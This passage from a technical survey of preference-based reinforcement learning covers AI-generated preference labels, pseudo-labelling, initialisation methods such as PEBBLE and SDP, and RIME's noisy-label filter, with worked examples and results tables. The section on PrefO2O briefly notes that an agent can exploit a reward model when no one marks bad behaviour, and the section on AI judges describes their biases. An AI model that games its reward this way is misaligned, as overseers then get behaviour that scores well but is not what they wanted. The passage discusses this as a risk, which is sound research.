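A large vision-language model takes about 5 seconds per query. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, use a smaller kind of model that writes no text. It converts an image and a task description into two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. Their method, PrefVLM, adds up the similarities over each segment and labels the segment with the higher total as preferred. (The preprint's formula reverses the label.) Labelling this way takes less than 0.009 seconds, but agents trained on these labels alone failed, so PrefVLM also gets some labels from a person.

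The same group's later method, ROVED, from Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, uses the same filter and allows the "person" to be a large vision-language model. After an initial 250 bought labels, both methods repeat this cycle:

1. The small model labels a batch of pairs.
2. For each label, the program computes −log P, where P is the probability that the reward model gives to that label.
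3. If the result is below a lower threshold, the program keeps the label.
4. If it is above 6.9, which means that P is below 0.001, the program reverses the label.
5. A sample of the pairs in between goes to the person, up to a limit.
6. All the labels train the reward model, and the person's labels also train two small layers added to the small model.

PrefVLM draws its sample at random. ROVED takes up to 32 pairs from each batch of 128.

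The lower threshold is

τ = −log ρ + 0.5ρ + βs,

where ρ is the largest loss among the labels kept last time, s is the standard deviation of −log P, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training. With ρ = 0.5 and s = 0.4, the threshold starts at 2.14 and ends at 1.34. The program therefore keeps labels with P above 12% at first and above 26% later. In this example, a pair that the reward model considers a coin toss goes straight into training with the small model's label. The person sees the pairs on which the two models contradict each other, which is a different notion of uncertainty from the disagreement between several reward models that Christiano and colleagues used.

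PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels matched PEBBLE with 2,000 on five robot-arm tasks. ROVED used half as many human labels as PEBBLE on most of its eight tasks, with reductions of 63.5% on pressing a button, 66.6% on sweeping and 80% on opening a drawer. ROVED was less successful when the pairs for human labelling were chosen at random instead of by its filter, but it could still beat PEBBLE with the same number of human labels. Part of the gain therefore comes from the extra machine labels, regardless of which pairs the person labels.

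Reusing a small model adapted to one task on a related task saves even more labels. With this reuse, PrefVLM needed 500 labels where PEBBLE needed 2,000, and ROVED needed as few as 2,500 where PEBBLE needed 25,000. These figures exclude the labels used for the earlier task. If PrefVLM uses 1,000 labels on the first task and 500 on the second, and PEBBLE uses 2,000 on each, PrefVLM saves 62.5% over both tasks, compared with 75% on the second task alone.

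Neither paper describes any human annotators. Ghosh and colleagues set ROVED's budgets by running PEBBLE on many tasks with up to 30,000 labels per task. That would have been a lot of work for people, so a scripted teacher probably provided the labels. A scripted teacher judges difficult pairs as accurately as easy ones, but people make more mistakes when a pair is difficult. If the filter sends people many difficult pairs, the real savings will be smaller.

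When Gemini gave the preference labels instead of a person, ROVED did at least as well with 10,000 queries as RL-VLM-F did with 20,000. At 5 seconds per query, that saves about 14 hours.

### Generated behaviour

An AI model can also supply the behaviour to compare. This helps early in training, when both segments in a pair usually show aimless movement and neither is clearly better. In RL-SaLLM-F (2025), a language model receives the states and actions as numbers, labels the pair, and writes a better trajectory. The method then automatically labels the written trajectory as preferred over the original.

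Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *PRIMT* that RL-SaLLM-F struggled early in training on tasks with many state and action variables. They attribute this to the language model's failure to write good trajectories number by number, which makes the automatic preference false. In PRIMT, the language model instead writes a plan and then a program for each step. Running the programs from different starting positions gives trajectories for the replay buffer before training begins. AI models judge these trajectories like any other behaviour, so they are not assumed to be good.

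During training, PRIMT also makes worse copies of preferred trajectories. The language model finds a step that mattered, changes it slightly (for example, by delaying the gripper), and checks that the result is worse. An extra loss then trains the reward model to score the original higher at the changed steps and to give equal rewards everywhere else. The reward model can therefore learn which step earned the preference, which it can't get from an ordinary comparison. Removing these copies clearly lowered final success in both tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it, while removing the initial trajectories mainly slowed early learning.

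The edited copies are not always physically possible, because the rest of the trajectory stays the same apart from some smoothing around the change. For example, a robot that closes its gripper too late may miss the block, but the edited copy still shows the block rising.

These preferences differ from virtual ones in where the behaviour comes from and what decides the label:

| Kind of pair | Preferred item | Other item | What decides the label |
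|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual preference in PbAIL | Recorded behaviour | The agent's behaviour | A fixed rule |
| Improved trajectory in RL-SaLLM-F | A language model's invention | The agent's behaviour | A fixed rule |
| Initial trajectory in PRIMT | Either | Either | AI models' judgement |
| Edited copy in PRIMT | A trajectory that AI models preferred | The same trajectory with a flaw | The edit, checked by a language model |

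RL-SaLLM-F uses a rule similar to PbAIL's. PbAIL's rule usually fails late in training, but RL-SaLLM-F's can be false from the first pair if the language model doesn't accurately represent how the robot moves.

For its ordinary labels, PRIMT combines a language model, which receives the trajectories as numbers and is better at following changes over time, with a vision-language model, which receives selected frames and is better at judging positions. It queries each model several times, shuffling the order of the two trajectories, and takes the majority answer. The confidence in that answer is normally the average of the model's stated confidence and the share of votes. For example, if four of five answers agree and their average stated confidence is 0.7, the result is (0.7 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.75. When the two models disagree, PRIMT favours the vision-language model if the trajectories look very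 different, and the language model if one trajectory is much jerkier than the other. If both models have low confidence, it records no preference.

PRIMT beat methods that used only one kind of model on eight simulated tasks. On two of them it even beat a scripted teacher's labels, though the agents in that comparison did not have the generated trajectories. Simply giving one model images and numbers together worked badly. Replacing GPT-4o with its smaller version cut the cost by 94% and performance by 16% to 26%.

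### Pseudo-labels and errors that reinforce themselves

A pseudo-label is a label that an algorithm infers for an unlabelled pair from existing labels. SURF (2022) uses the reward model to predict these labels, and adds a pair to the training data with its predicted label if the model's confidence is high enough. At a confidence threshold of 0.99, the pair's predicted returns must differ by at least log 99, or about 4.6.

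However, a reward model can be confident in a wrong label. Suppose ten human labels happen to favour faster segments, and the reward model learns to reward speed. It scores a fast, clumsy segment 5 points above a slow, careful one, which makes it 99.3% confident, so the wrong label passes the threshold. Training on that label widens the gap, and more pairs of the same kind pass. If a person then labels one such pair correctly, that label pulls the scores together with a strength of 0.993, while each wrong pseudo-label pushes them apart with a strength of only 0.0067. But about 148 wrong pseudo-labels are enough to cancel the correct label, and a method that draws on 10,000 unlabelled pairs can easily produce that many. A higher threshold doesn't solve this, because the model is most confident about the pattern it has learned, whether or not that pattern is right.

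PrefVLM showed a related failure. When Ghosh and colleagues used the filter without any human labels, the reward model learned the small model's mistakes and was then used to filter further labels. This made the errors worse, and the agents did not improve much.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this loop by labelling segments without the reward model. Its method, VOTP, uses a video model trained on clips of everyday human activities to convert every segment into a list of numbers. It then uses optimal transport, which matches two sets of items so that the total distance between matched items is as small as possible. The result is a table μ, where μ(A, C) is how much of the labelled segment A is matched to the unlabelled segment C.

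To compare two unlabelled segments C and D, VOTP goes through every labelled pair in which A beat B and adds up

μ(A, C) μ(B, D) − μ(A, D) μ(B, C).

VOTP divides the total by its largest possible value, so the score lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the only labelled pair is A and B, with A preferred, and that μ(A, C) = μ(B, D) = 0.4 and μ(A, D) = μ(B, C) = 0.1. The total is 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15 and the largest possible value is 0.25, so the score is 0.6. VOTP labels C as preferred to D because C resembles A and D resembles B. It discards pairs whose scores are too close to zero.

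Luu and colleagues started with ten labelled pairs, plus 10,000 unlabelled pairs for each walking task and 50,000 for each robot-arm task. Walking scores are normalised returns and the other scores are success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs. All columns use the same offline learning algorithm.

| Dataset | Zero rewards | Ten labels only | SURF | VOTP | True labels for all pairs | Accuracy of VOTP's labels |
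|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 28.0 | 36.5 | 9.3 | 91.1 | 91.3 | – |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.6 | 89.1 | 65.5 | 105.7 | 101.9 | 90.3% |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 19.4 | 32.4 | 64.9 | 66.3 | 66.9 | 98.8% |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 100.7 | 103.4 | 103.2 | 108.1 | 109.6 | 93.6% |
| Open a door | 59.6 | 36.8 | 74.4 | 84.0 | 90.4 | 93.1% |
| Open a drawer | 61.0 | 36.0 | 57.6 | 71.2 | 80.4 | 97.4% |
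| Slide a plate | 38.4 | 15.2 | 23.2 | 57.6 | 62.4 | 95.2% |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 46.6 | 36.0 | 40.8 | 57.6 | 59.0 | 67.0% |

The accuracy figures leave out ties. On both Hopper datasets, SURF did worse than training on the ten labels alone, which Luu and colleagues attribute to the self-reinforcing errors described above. It helped on all four robot-arm tasks.

The zero-reward column shows that on every robot-arm task, a reward model fitted to ten labels did worse than no reward at all, so beating that model is not much of an achievement. VOTP also beat zero rewards everywhere, by 10 to 24 points on the robot-arm tasks but by only 7 on Walker2d's medium-expert data, where the recordings are already good. Label accuracy and task success were again only loosely connected on Sweeping, where a third of the pseudo-labels were wrong but the agent did nearly as well as with true labels.

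VOTP's distances don't change as the reward model trains, so its errors cannot grow from round to round. But if one of the ten labels is wrong, the error can still spread to every pair that resembles the mislabelled one. A scripted teacher gave the ten labels for every dataset except Hopper's medium-replay data, which people labelled. When people also labelled the other seven datasets in a further test, the average score fell only from 78.6 to 75.5. But the score on Walker2d's medium-expert data fell from 108.1 to 90.8, which is below the score with zero rewards.

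### Preferences from progress through a task

*Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) presents PGPG, a method that needs a few expert demonstrations but no preference labels. PGPG compares camera images from each of the robot's attempts with those in a demonstration. For step t of the attempt and image j of the demonstration, it computes a match P(t, j) between 0 and 1. It also keeps a coverage score C(t, j), which is either image j's score one step earlier or the product of P(t, j) and the current score of the image before j, whichever is larger. If the image before j has a score of 0.9 and the match is 0.8, the product is 0.72, so image j's score rises to 0.72 unless it was already higher.

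C(t, j) is high only if the robot has already passed through every stage up to j in the right order. The robot's progress at step t is C for the second-to-last image multiplied by the current match with the last image.

PGPG scores a segment by how much progress increases over it. Adding up the progress at each step would give misleading labels, because a robot that stands still for ten steps at a progress of 0.8 would score 8, while one that advances steadily from 0.1 to 0.6 would score about 3.5. PGPG scores them 0 and 0.5. When there are several demonstrations, each segment keeps its best score, so the robot can follow one expert's approach at first and another's later.

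The starting policies in the experiments succeeded in about 40% of attempts. Luu and colleagues collected 500 attempts per task, generated preferences and trained the policy directly on those preferences, much as in PLARE. The figures are percentage success rates over three runs.

| How PGPG scores a segment | Lift | Can | Square | Transport | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of progress | 32.0 | 70.7 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 41.3 |
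| Increase in progress | 96.7 | 89.3 | 72.0 | 58.7 | 56.0 |

On Lift, where the robot only has to pick up a block, the misleading sums left the policy worse than it started.

PGPG discards pairs whose scores differ by less than a cut-off. Raising the cut-off made the labels more accurate but left fewer of them. Success was highest at a moderate cut-off and fell sharply at the strictest one, even though the labels there were almost perfect. Luu and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations in two tasks and found that 10 to 20 were enough.

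On Transport and Tool Hang, PGPG beat preferences computed from the task's own reward, which is nearly always zero and makes most pairs look tied. It should do badly on tasks where the robot has to undo some of its progress, for example by moving an object out of the way and back. Like virtual preferences, it also gives a robot little credit for finding a shortcut past one of the demonstrated stages.

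### AI feedback for language models

Language model developers use the same procedure with written answers instead of images. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic had a model choose which of two answers better followed a written principle, then trained a preference model on its choices. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024) found that AI labels worked about as well as human ones for summaries and dialogue.

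How often an AI judge agrees with people is hard to interpret on its own, because people also disagree with each other. If each person errs 16% of the time, as estimated earlier, a perfect judge would match a single annotator only 84% of the time. A judge that matched the annotator 70% of the time would have an error rate of about 21%, if its mistakes were independent of the annotator's.

AI judges also have systematic biases. Many favour the answer they see first, or the longer one. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour answers from models trained on text that the judge, or a closely related model, had written. This matters when a developer uses one family of models both to write training data and to judge the models trained on it.

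Asking an AI judge to compare two answers in both orders and averaging the results corrects for its bias towards the first answer. If the judge gives answer A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 55%. This doesn't correct a bias towards longer answers, because changing the order doesn't change their length. More labels from the same judge will repeat the length bias, so an audit of AI labels should break the errors down by the answers' length and by the model that wrote them.

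## Starting the policy and reward model before training on preferences

Labels collected early in training take about as much effort as later ones, but they usually give the reward model less information. An untrained agent moves at random, so the annotator has to choose between two failed attempts.

### Why a random start wastes preferences

In Cheetah-run, a simulated robot has to run, and a perfect step earns a reward of 1. When Muslimani and Taylor (2025) ran a random policy on this task in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, no step earned more than 0.007. A 50-step segment of such behaviour earns at most 0.35, so two segments differ by at most 0.35. An annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model would pick the better one with a probability of at most σ(0.35) = 0.59. By the formula given earlier, labelling with that many errors takes over 30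 times as many labels as error-free labelling. Once the robot runs, two segments can easily differ by 5 points, and the error rate for such a pair is below 1%.

Even correct answers help little when they only rank different ways of twitching. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person's preferences convey a few hundred bits of information per hour of labeling, and point out that people cannot convey much when the clips show little variety. Muslimani and Taylor had to tell their participants to prefer the clip where the pole swung higher, even if both were bad.

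Error-free scripted teachers rank even such close pairs correctly, so experiments with them may understate how much a better start would help human annotators.

### PEBBLE: exploring before anyone judges

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) introduced the algorithm that many later papers use as a baseline. Before asking for preferences, it trains the policy to visit states unlike those it has already visited. The reward for reaching a state s is

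r(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖,

where s_k is the k-th nearest neighbour of s among the stored states. Suppose k = 1, the state is just a position on a line, and the agent has visited 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Moving to 0.25 earns log 0.05 = −3.0, while moving to 1.2 earns log 1 = 0, so the agent heads for 1.2. As it returns there, the neighbours get closer and the reward falls.

Exploring first initialises the policy and fills the replay buffer, but the reward model still starts from random weights. Its early predictions are poor, so PEBBLE recomputes every stored reward after each update to the reward model. If the model first assigned a reward of 0.9 to rolling on the floor and now assigns 0.1, an agent learning from the old reward would keep rolling. On Quadruped, relabelling improved performance a lot, and exploring first improved it further.

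The method needs no data, but it does need an environment where exploring is safe and takes few resources. It also assumes that variety in the state is relevant to the task. A robot arm can keep producing new joint angles by waving in empty air, but annotators learn nothing from those clips about how well it would push a cylinder.

### Behaviour cloning: starting near the demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues trained their Atari agents to copy human play before collecting any preferences. The cloning loss raises the estimated value of each demonstrated action above that of the alternatives by a set margin. Using a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, helped significantly, and using half worked about as well as using all of them.

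In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained without demonstrations made no progress, even with 6,800 labels from a scripted teacher. In Qbert, 1,100 labels with demonstrations gave better results than 6,800 without. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. Annotators also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips where the agent seemed to head in a promising direction, but the resulting rewards trapped it in repetitive behaviour.

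Cloning initialises only the policy. PbAIL clones too, but it also has to initialise its reliability network.

A cloned agent learns the demonstrator's faults, and in this set-up it keeps training on them because the demonstrations stay in the replay buffer and the cloning loss stays on. In Enduro, where the demonstrator played relatively poorly, demonstrations lowered the agents' scores. Phasing out the cloning loss during training did not significantly improve performance across the games.

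Private Eye had the opposite problem, which shows that a bad reward model can ruin a good starting policy. Cloning alone worked well, but preference training seriously damaged the result unless the researchers also used the demonstrations to generate labels.

### SDP: learning what bad behaviour looks like

Muslimani and Taylor's method, sub-optimal data pre-training (SDP), pre-trains the reward model as well. It takes recordings of behaviour known to be poor and labels every step with the lowest possible reward, r_min. PbAIL does almost the reverse, ranking its stored recordings above the agent's behaviour.

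Formally, a segment qualifies as sub-optimal if r(s, a) − r_min < ε at every step, for some small ε. Nobody can check this without the true reward, so in practice the user picks recordings that probably satisfy it. In most of the experiments these were 50,000 steps of a random policy, with r_min = 0. The method then works as follows:

1. Train the reward model to minimise the average of (r̂(s, a) − r_min)² over the recordings, where r̂ is its prediction.
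2. Put the recordings in the agent's replay buffer with the same labels.
3. Let the agent act and learn for a while, typically 5,000 to 20,000 steps, and store the new behaviour separately.
4. Ask for preferences on the new behaviour only, and continue with any ordinary preference-based algorithm.

An untrained reward model gives random movements arbitrary rewards, and the agent pursues the highest of these until training on preferences corrects the model. The pre-training removes these differences in reward without using any labels. The third step then moves the agent away from the recorded behaviour, so that annotators do not have to judge it again.

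The reward model's low initial outputs alone do not explain the benefit. Pre-training the reward model on random numbers instead of real states produced significantly worse agents. Setting all its weights to zero also produced significantly worse agents, but this is a weaker test because such networks train badly anyway. Adding the zero-labelled data to the buffer without pre-training the reward model gave a score of 104 on Walker-walk, about a quarter of the full method's score.

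The table compares PEBBLE with and without SDP, using a scripted teacher and five runs per result. Scores are returns out of 1,000 for the first four tasks and success rates for the others.

| Task | Preferences | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 48 | 226 | 534 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 174 | 490 |
| Cheetah-run | 200 | 583 | 705 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 350 | 753 |
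| Hammer | 7,500 | 10% | 66% |
| Door-unlock | 500 | 42% | 80% |
| Door-lock | 500 | 38% | 80% |
| Drawer-open | 1,000 | 4% | 36% |
| Window-open | 200 | 34% | 54% |

Muslimani and Taylor also added SDP to three algorithms built on PEBBLE. SDP significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and never made either significantly worse. Their p-values match one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would leave 20 significant improvements, still far more than chance would produce. The baselines had access to the same random recordings, so extra data do not explain the gain.

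Muslimani and Taylor then tested SDP with 16 people. Seven taught a pendulum to swing up and 12 taught a cart to balance a pole, with three doing both. Each person gave 40 or 48 preferences per algorithm, and in each task SDP significantly outperformed PEBBLE on at least one of the two measures. Fewer than half of the 45 preference-learning studies they surveyed involved people other than the authors.

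The two tasks are easy, though, and 12 of the 16 participants had a background in AI. The study found no significant differences between demographic groups, but the groups were too small to rule out a difference. On the cart task, the learning score averaged 11,045 for participants with a degree and 6,248 for those without.

### When the bad data contain good steps

SDP still works when a fair amount of its "bad" data shows good behaviour. On Quadruped-walk, some of the random policy's steps earned nearly the maximum reward, yet SDP scored more than twice as high as PEBBLE. Recordings of partly trained policies on related tasks worked about as well as recordings of a random policy on the task itself, even though the partly trained policies reached 15% to 20% of a trained policy's performance.

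PbAIL's novice recordings came from agents at a similar level, 20% of final performance, and PbAIL treats them as behavior to improve on. Treating such recordings as either good or poor can be useful, because the performance they show falls between that of an untrained agent and that of a fully trained one.

The zero labels do limited harm because SDP drops them from the reward model's training once preferences arrive. After pre-training, a segment of good steps and a segment of bad ones both score about 0, so the model gives each a 50% chance of winning. The first correct preference then pulls the scores apart with a strength of 0.5. A false virtual preference is more harmful because it can keep pushing the scores the wrong way for as long as training continues. Zero labels also do harm if they persist. Performance suffered when Muslimani and Taylor left the replay buffer's labels at zero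 instead of updating them with the reward model.

SDP failed when it was given recordings from a fully trained Cheetah-run policy. The reward model had learned to give the best behaviour the lowest reward, while unfamiliar behaviour could still score higher by chance, and the limited preferences did not correct this. Watching a few dozen clips before labelling a dataset as bad is an easy precaution.

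### Representations that need no rewards

Instead of learning that some behaviour is bad, an agent can first learn what its actions lead to. This is how Yang and colleagues start their offline method, published in 2026. From recordings without rewards or preferences, they train two networks, F and B, so that

F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ≈ the discounted number of future visits to s′ after taking action a in state s.

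The vector z specifies a task and is an input to a policy trained alongside the networks. Choosing z selects a behaviour the policy has already learned from the recordings.

Preferences then only have to find the right z. Write b₁ and b₂ for the average of B over the states in two segments. The probability of preferring the first is

P = σ(z · b₁ − z · b₂),

which is the Bradley–Terry model with a few hundred numbers to fit instead of a whole network. Suppose b₁ = (0.8, 0.1), b₂ = (0.2, 0.5) and z = (1, 0). The scores are 0.8 and 0.2, so P is 0.65, and a preference for the first segment moves z in the direction (0.6, −0.4). With B fixed, this search has no misleading local optima. The full method also adjusts F, B and the policy as it fits the preferences.

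In practice, Yang and colleagues use cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1. The gap between two scores therefore cannot exceed 2, and a flipped label has at most 7.4 times the influence of a correct one. In the ordinary model, this ratio has no upper limit. The limit may be one reason their method tolerated noisy labels well.

The table gives average returns over four tasks per robot with 2,000 preferences from a scripted teacher. The recordings came from exploration, so they contain little good behaviour to imitate.

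| Robot | Best earlier offline method | Fitting z only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| PointMass, a point moving through a maze | 338 | 69 | 571 |

Cutting the number of preferences from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance on Quadruped by only about 10%. Pre-training takes a lot of computation (3 million training steps), but one pre-trained model can be used for every task with the same robot.

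The method depends heavily on data coverage. The maze recordings rarely reach the bottom right corner, and when that corner was the goal, the full method scored 6, compared with 78 for the best earlier method.

### PrefO2O: bringing preferences from other tasks

PrefO2O, which Wang and colleagues published in 2026, starts with human preferences collected offline on related tasks, then trains online on a new task without collecting any human preferences on it. Most of the experiments used two or three related tasks, with 100 human labels for each.

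Three networks learn together from the source tasks. An encoder converts each segment into a vector, even if the robots have different numbers of joints. An autoencoder compresses the difference between the two segments in a pair and learns to reconstruct it. A reward model scores the encoded segments. Training on the new task updates the encoder and the reward model but not the autoencoder, which serves as a fixed standard for how familiar a new pair is.

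PrefO2O labels each new pair by matching it to labelled source pairs with optimal transport and taking a weighted vote. The pair's weight in the Bradley–Terry loss is

w = (share of the vote for the winning label) × exp(−d / d̄),

where d is the autoencoder's reconstruction error on the new pair and d̄ its average error on the source pairs. If 70% of the vote agrees and the error is average, the weight is 0.7 × 0.37 = 0.26. If the error is three times the average, the weight falls to 0.03. Early batches consist mostly of familiar pairs, and unfamiliar ones gradually take over.

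In simulation, PrefO2O matched or beat agents trained from scratch on a scripted teacher's labels for the new task, and sometimes agents trained on the true reward. It could outperform the latter without having better labels than the true ones, because it had a head start and they did not. Without the transferred reward model, agents learned more slowly at first but caught up on several tasks. When the source and target robots differed, performance dropped by 5 to 15 percentage points. On a real robot arm, PrefO2O stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and moved objects into a container in 6 of 10, compared with 2 and 1 for an earlier transfer method.

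Continuing to train the reward model is sensible, since a finished, frozen reward model did not do significantly better than one trained alongside the agent in any of Ibarz and colleagues' nine games. But PrefO2O updates its reward model using its own inferred labels, so nobody marks bad behaviour when the agent finds a way to exploit the reward. Any misjudgement that annotators made consistently on the source tasks would also carry over. The method also cannot transfer a preference for something that didn't matter in any source task, such as gentle handling if every object in those tasks was unbreakable.

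### Choosing a start

| Available before labelling | Start to try | What it initialises | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a simulator | PEBBLE's exploration | Policy, replay buffer | The varied behaviour has little to do with the task |
| A few competent demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | Policy | The agent keeps the demonstrator's faults |
| Poor recordings, or a random policy to make them | SDP | Reward model, policy, replay buffer | The recordings are better than assumed |
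| Many varied recordings of one robot, for several tasks | Reward-free representations | State features, a family of policies | The recordings miss the states that matter |
| About 100 labelled pairs on each of a few related tasks | PrefO2O | Encoder, reward model | The new task depends on something new |

Some of these methods can be combined. Muslimani and Taylor ran SDP on top of PEBBLE's exploration, and on most tasks they also labelled the exploration steps as bad behaviour.

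### Two warning signs

After SDP's pre-training, the reward model should give nearly the same output for all poor behaviour. If its outputs are still almost constant after several batches of preferences, it has not learned the task. Yang and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they fitted an ordinary reward model to preferences on two Walker tasks. Its predictions bunched in the middle of the range, and the policies it selected got much less reward than those selected with the true reward. A loss on held-out preferences that stays near 0.69, the value for guessing, also suggests this problem.

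The check has to use the reward model's raw outputs. Ibarz and colleagues rescale their rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05, which is good practice when the reward model works. But if the raw standard deviation is 0.0005, rescaling multiplies meaningless differences by 100, and the agent then maximises them.

Some loss of performance is normal when preference training begins, because the objective changes, but a lasting collapse, as in Private Eye, suggests that the reward model ranks the starting behaviour too low. One way to test for this is to save a copy of the starting policy and have annotators compare its clips with the current agent's. If the old clips usually win while the predicted reward rises, policy updates should stop until the reward model has been refit with those comparisons added to its training data. RIME addresses a drop at this same point with a warm start for the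 reward model.

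## Filtering and correcting wrong labels during training

A deep network usually fits the regular patterns in its training data before it memorises the exceptions. Suppose 80 of 100 labels prefer the segment where a robot stays upright, and the other 20 are random mistakes. An update that rewards upright posture lowers the loss on 80 labels, while memorising a mistake lowers it on only one. So for part of training, the reward model predicts the right answer even for the mislabelled pairs, and the wrong labels have a noticeably larger loss than the correct ones.

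Filters use that loss to decide which labels to drop or reverse, whereas the reliability networks described earlier keep every label and give each a weight. Filtering must happen before the network memorises the wrong labels, which it will do if it trains for long enough. The method also requires the mistakes to have no consistent pattern. If annotators consistently prefer fast, clumsy movements, the network can learn that pattern as easily as any other, and the correct labels then have the large losses.

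### RIME's two thresholds

*RIME* introduced the filter that later papers use as their baseline. It starts from a bound. Suppose every correct label has a loss of at most ρ. The reward model then gives the right answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − exp(−ρ) for the wrong one. A wrong label must therefore have a loss of at least

−log(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −log ρ + ρ/2.

With ρ = 0.1, correct labels have losses below 0.1 and wrong labels have losses above 2.35, so they are easy to separate. The two ranges overlap once ρ exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), which is the loss when the model gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. The bound therefore separates the labels cleanly only if the model already ranks every correctly labelled pair in the right order, which a reward model rarely does early in training.

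Nobody knows ρ in practice. RIME substitutes the largest loss among the labels it used in the previous round and adds a margin for uncertainty, which gives the lower threshold that PrefVLM and ROVED borrowed:

τ = −log ρ + ρ/2 + βs.

When ρ = 0.1, the losses have a standard deviation s of 0.1, and β is at its starting value of 3, τ is 2.30 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 2.65. As in those two methods, a fixed threshold of 6.9 determines which labels to reverse.

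| Probability the model gives to the label | Loss | What RIME does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | Keeps it |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | Drops it |
| 0.0005 | 7.60 | Reverses it |

Dropped labels stay in storage, so a label can return if the reward model changes.

The lower threshold tightens a lot during training. It settled at 0.97 on the Walker task and 0.71 on Button Press, so RIME kept only labels to which the reward model gave a probability above 38% and 49%, respectively. By then, RIME trains almost entirely on labels that the reward model already agrees with. This follows from the formula, in which τ settles at 0.70 if the largest kept loss is always just under the threshold and the margin shrinks to zero.

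Starting with a strict threshold works badly because it discards labels that contradict a reward model that has hardly learned anything. On Walker with 30% of labels wrong, a fixed threshold of 0.9 gave a return of 256, and the best of five fixed values gave 468, while the moving threshold gave 741.

### The warm start

PEBBLE's exploration phase leaves the reward model with random weights, so an early filter would compare the labels with arbitrary predictions. RIME uses the same phase to train the reward model to predict a normalized exploration bonus. It subtracts the average bonus, divides by three standard deviations and clips the result to between −1 and 1.

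When preference training begins, RIME keeps the policy, the reward model and the network that estimates the value of each action, while PEBBLE keeps only the policy. PEBBLE's new value network then learns from a reward model fitted to noisy labels, and its estimates can erase what the policy learned while exploring. With 30% of labels wrong on Walker and Quadruped, RIME's warm start made the drop in performance smaller and the recovery faster.

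The warm-started model has learned to reward novelty rather than progress on the task, so it can also rank some pairs wrongly and with confidence. RIME keeps all labels in its first round, so training on them may correct these errors.

### How much each part contributed

The main experiments covered six simulated tasks with ten runs each. A scripted teacher reversed 10% to 30% of the labels at random, like B-Pref's mistake teacher. On the button-pressing task with 30% errors, RIME succeeded in 80% of attempts and PEBBLE in 22%. Averaged over the error rates, RIME clearly led on four tasks and had a smaller, less certain lead on Hammer, but on Cheetah it matched PEBBLE (602 against 605). SURF and two other methods designed to need fewer labels did worse on average than PEBBLE on all six tasks.

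The researchers then removed parts of the method. These results are from five runs with 30% errors, measured as returns for Walker and success rates for Button Press.

| Version | Walker, 1,000 labels | Button Press, 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor warm start (PEBBLE) | 431 | 22.0% |
| Warm start only | 483 | 25.8% |
| Filter only | 457 | 64.7% |
| Warm start and reversing | 492 | 35.1% |
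| Warm start and dropping | 693 | 51.4% |
| Everything | 741 | 80.0% |

On Walker, the warm start alone added 52 points and the filter alone 26, but together they added 310. A filter needs a reasonable reward model to begin with, and 1,000 noisy labels were not enough to train one from random weights. At 10% errors on Walker, the filter without the warm start scored below PEBBLE (688 against 749). Button Press had 20 times as many labels, and there the filter alone produced most of the gain.

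### More errors, same number of labels

The 80% success rate on Button Press depends on extra labels, because the researchers doubled the number of labels once the error rate reached 20%. When they kept the number fixed, performance dropped sharply between error rates of 20% and 30%.

| Task | Labels | RIME, 10% errors | RIME, 20% | RIME, 30% | PEBBLE, 30% | RIME, 30%, more labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
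| Walker | 500 | 909 | 806 | 493 | 230 | 741 (twice as many) |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 484 | 400 | 117 | 125 | 301 (twice as many) |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 17.8% | 80.0% (twice as many) |
| Hammer | 20,000 | 46.5% | 41.2% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 58.5% (four times as many) |

With the smaller budget and 30% label errors, RIME was no better than PEBBLE on Quadruped and did worse on Hammer. A filter reduces the number of extra labels that noise requires, but it still needs enough labels for the true pattern to emerge first.

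At higher error rates, extra labels stop helping much. With 45% of labels wrong on Walker, increasing the number of labels from 1,000 to 10,000 raised the return only from 164 to 313. The researchers consider RIME to have failed at 45% errors on Walker and at 40% on Cheetah.

### The backflip test

The five students described earlier, whose labels contradicted an expert's reward function almost 40% of the time, judged the robot's backflips while it trained. For each student, the researchers trained one agent with RIME and one with PEBBLE at the same time, and shuffled the clips from both so that the student could not tell which algorithm had produced a clip. Each agent received 100 labels in batches of ten. Each session lasted 20 minutes, with about 5 minutes spent judging and the rest waiting for the agents. RIME significantly outperformed PEBBLE and learned consecutive backflips.

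If the students' errors had been random, 100 labels would have been worth about 4 correct ones, which is almost certainly too few to teach a backflip. The students probably erred on close calls, or had a different idea of a good backflip from the expert's. The experiment is therefore good evidence that RIME helps with real novices' labels, but not that it can cope with random errors at that rate.

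### Robust losses and label smoothing

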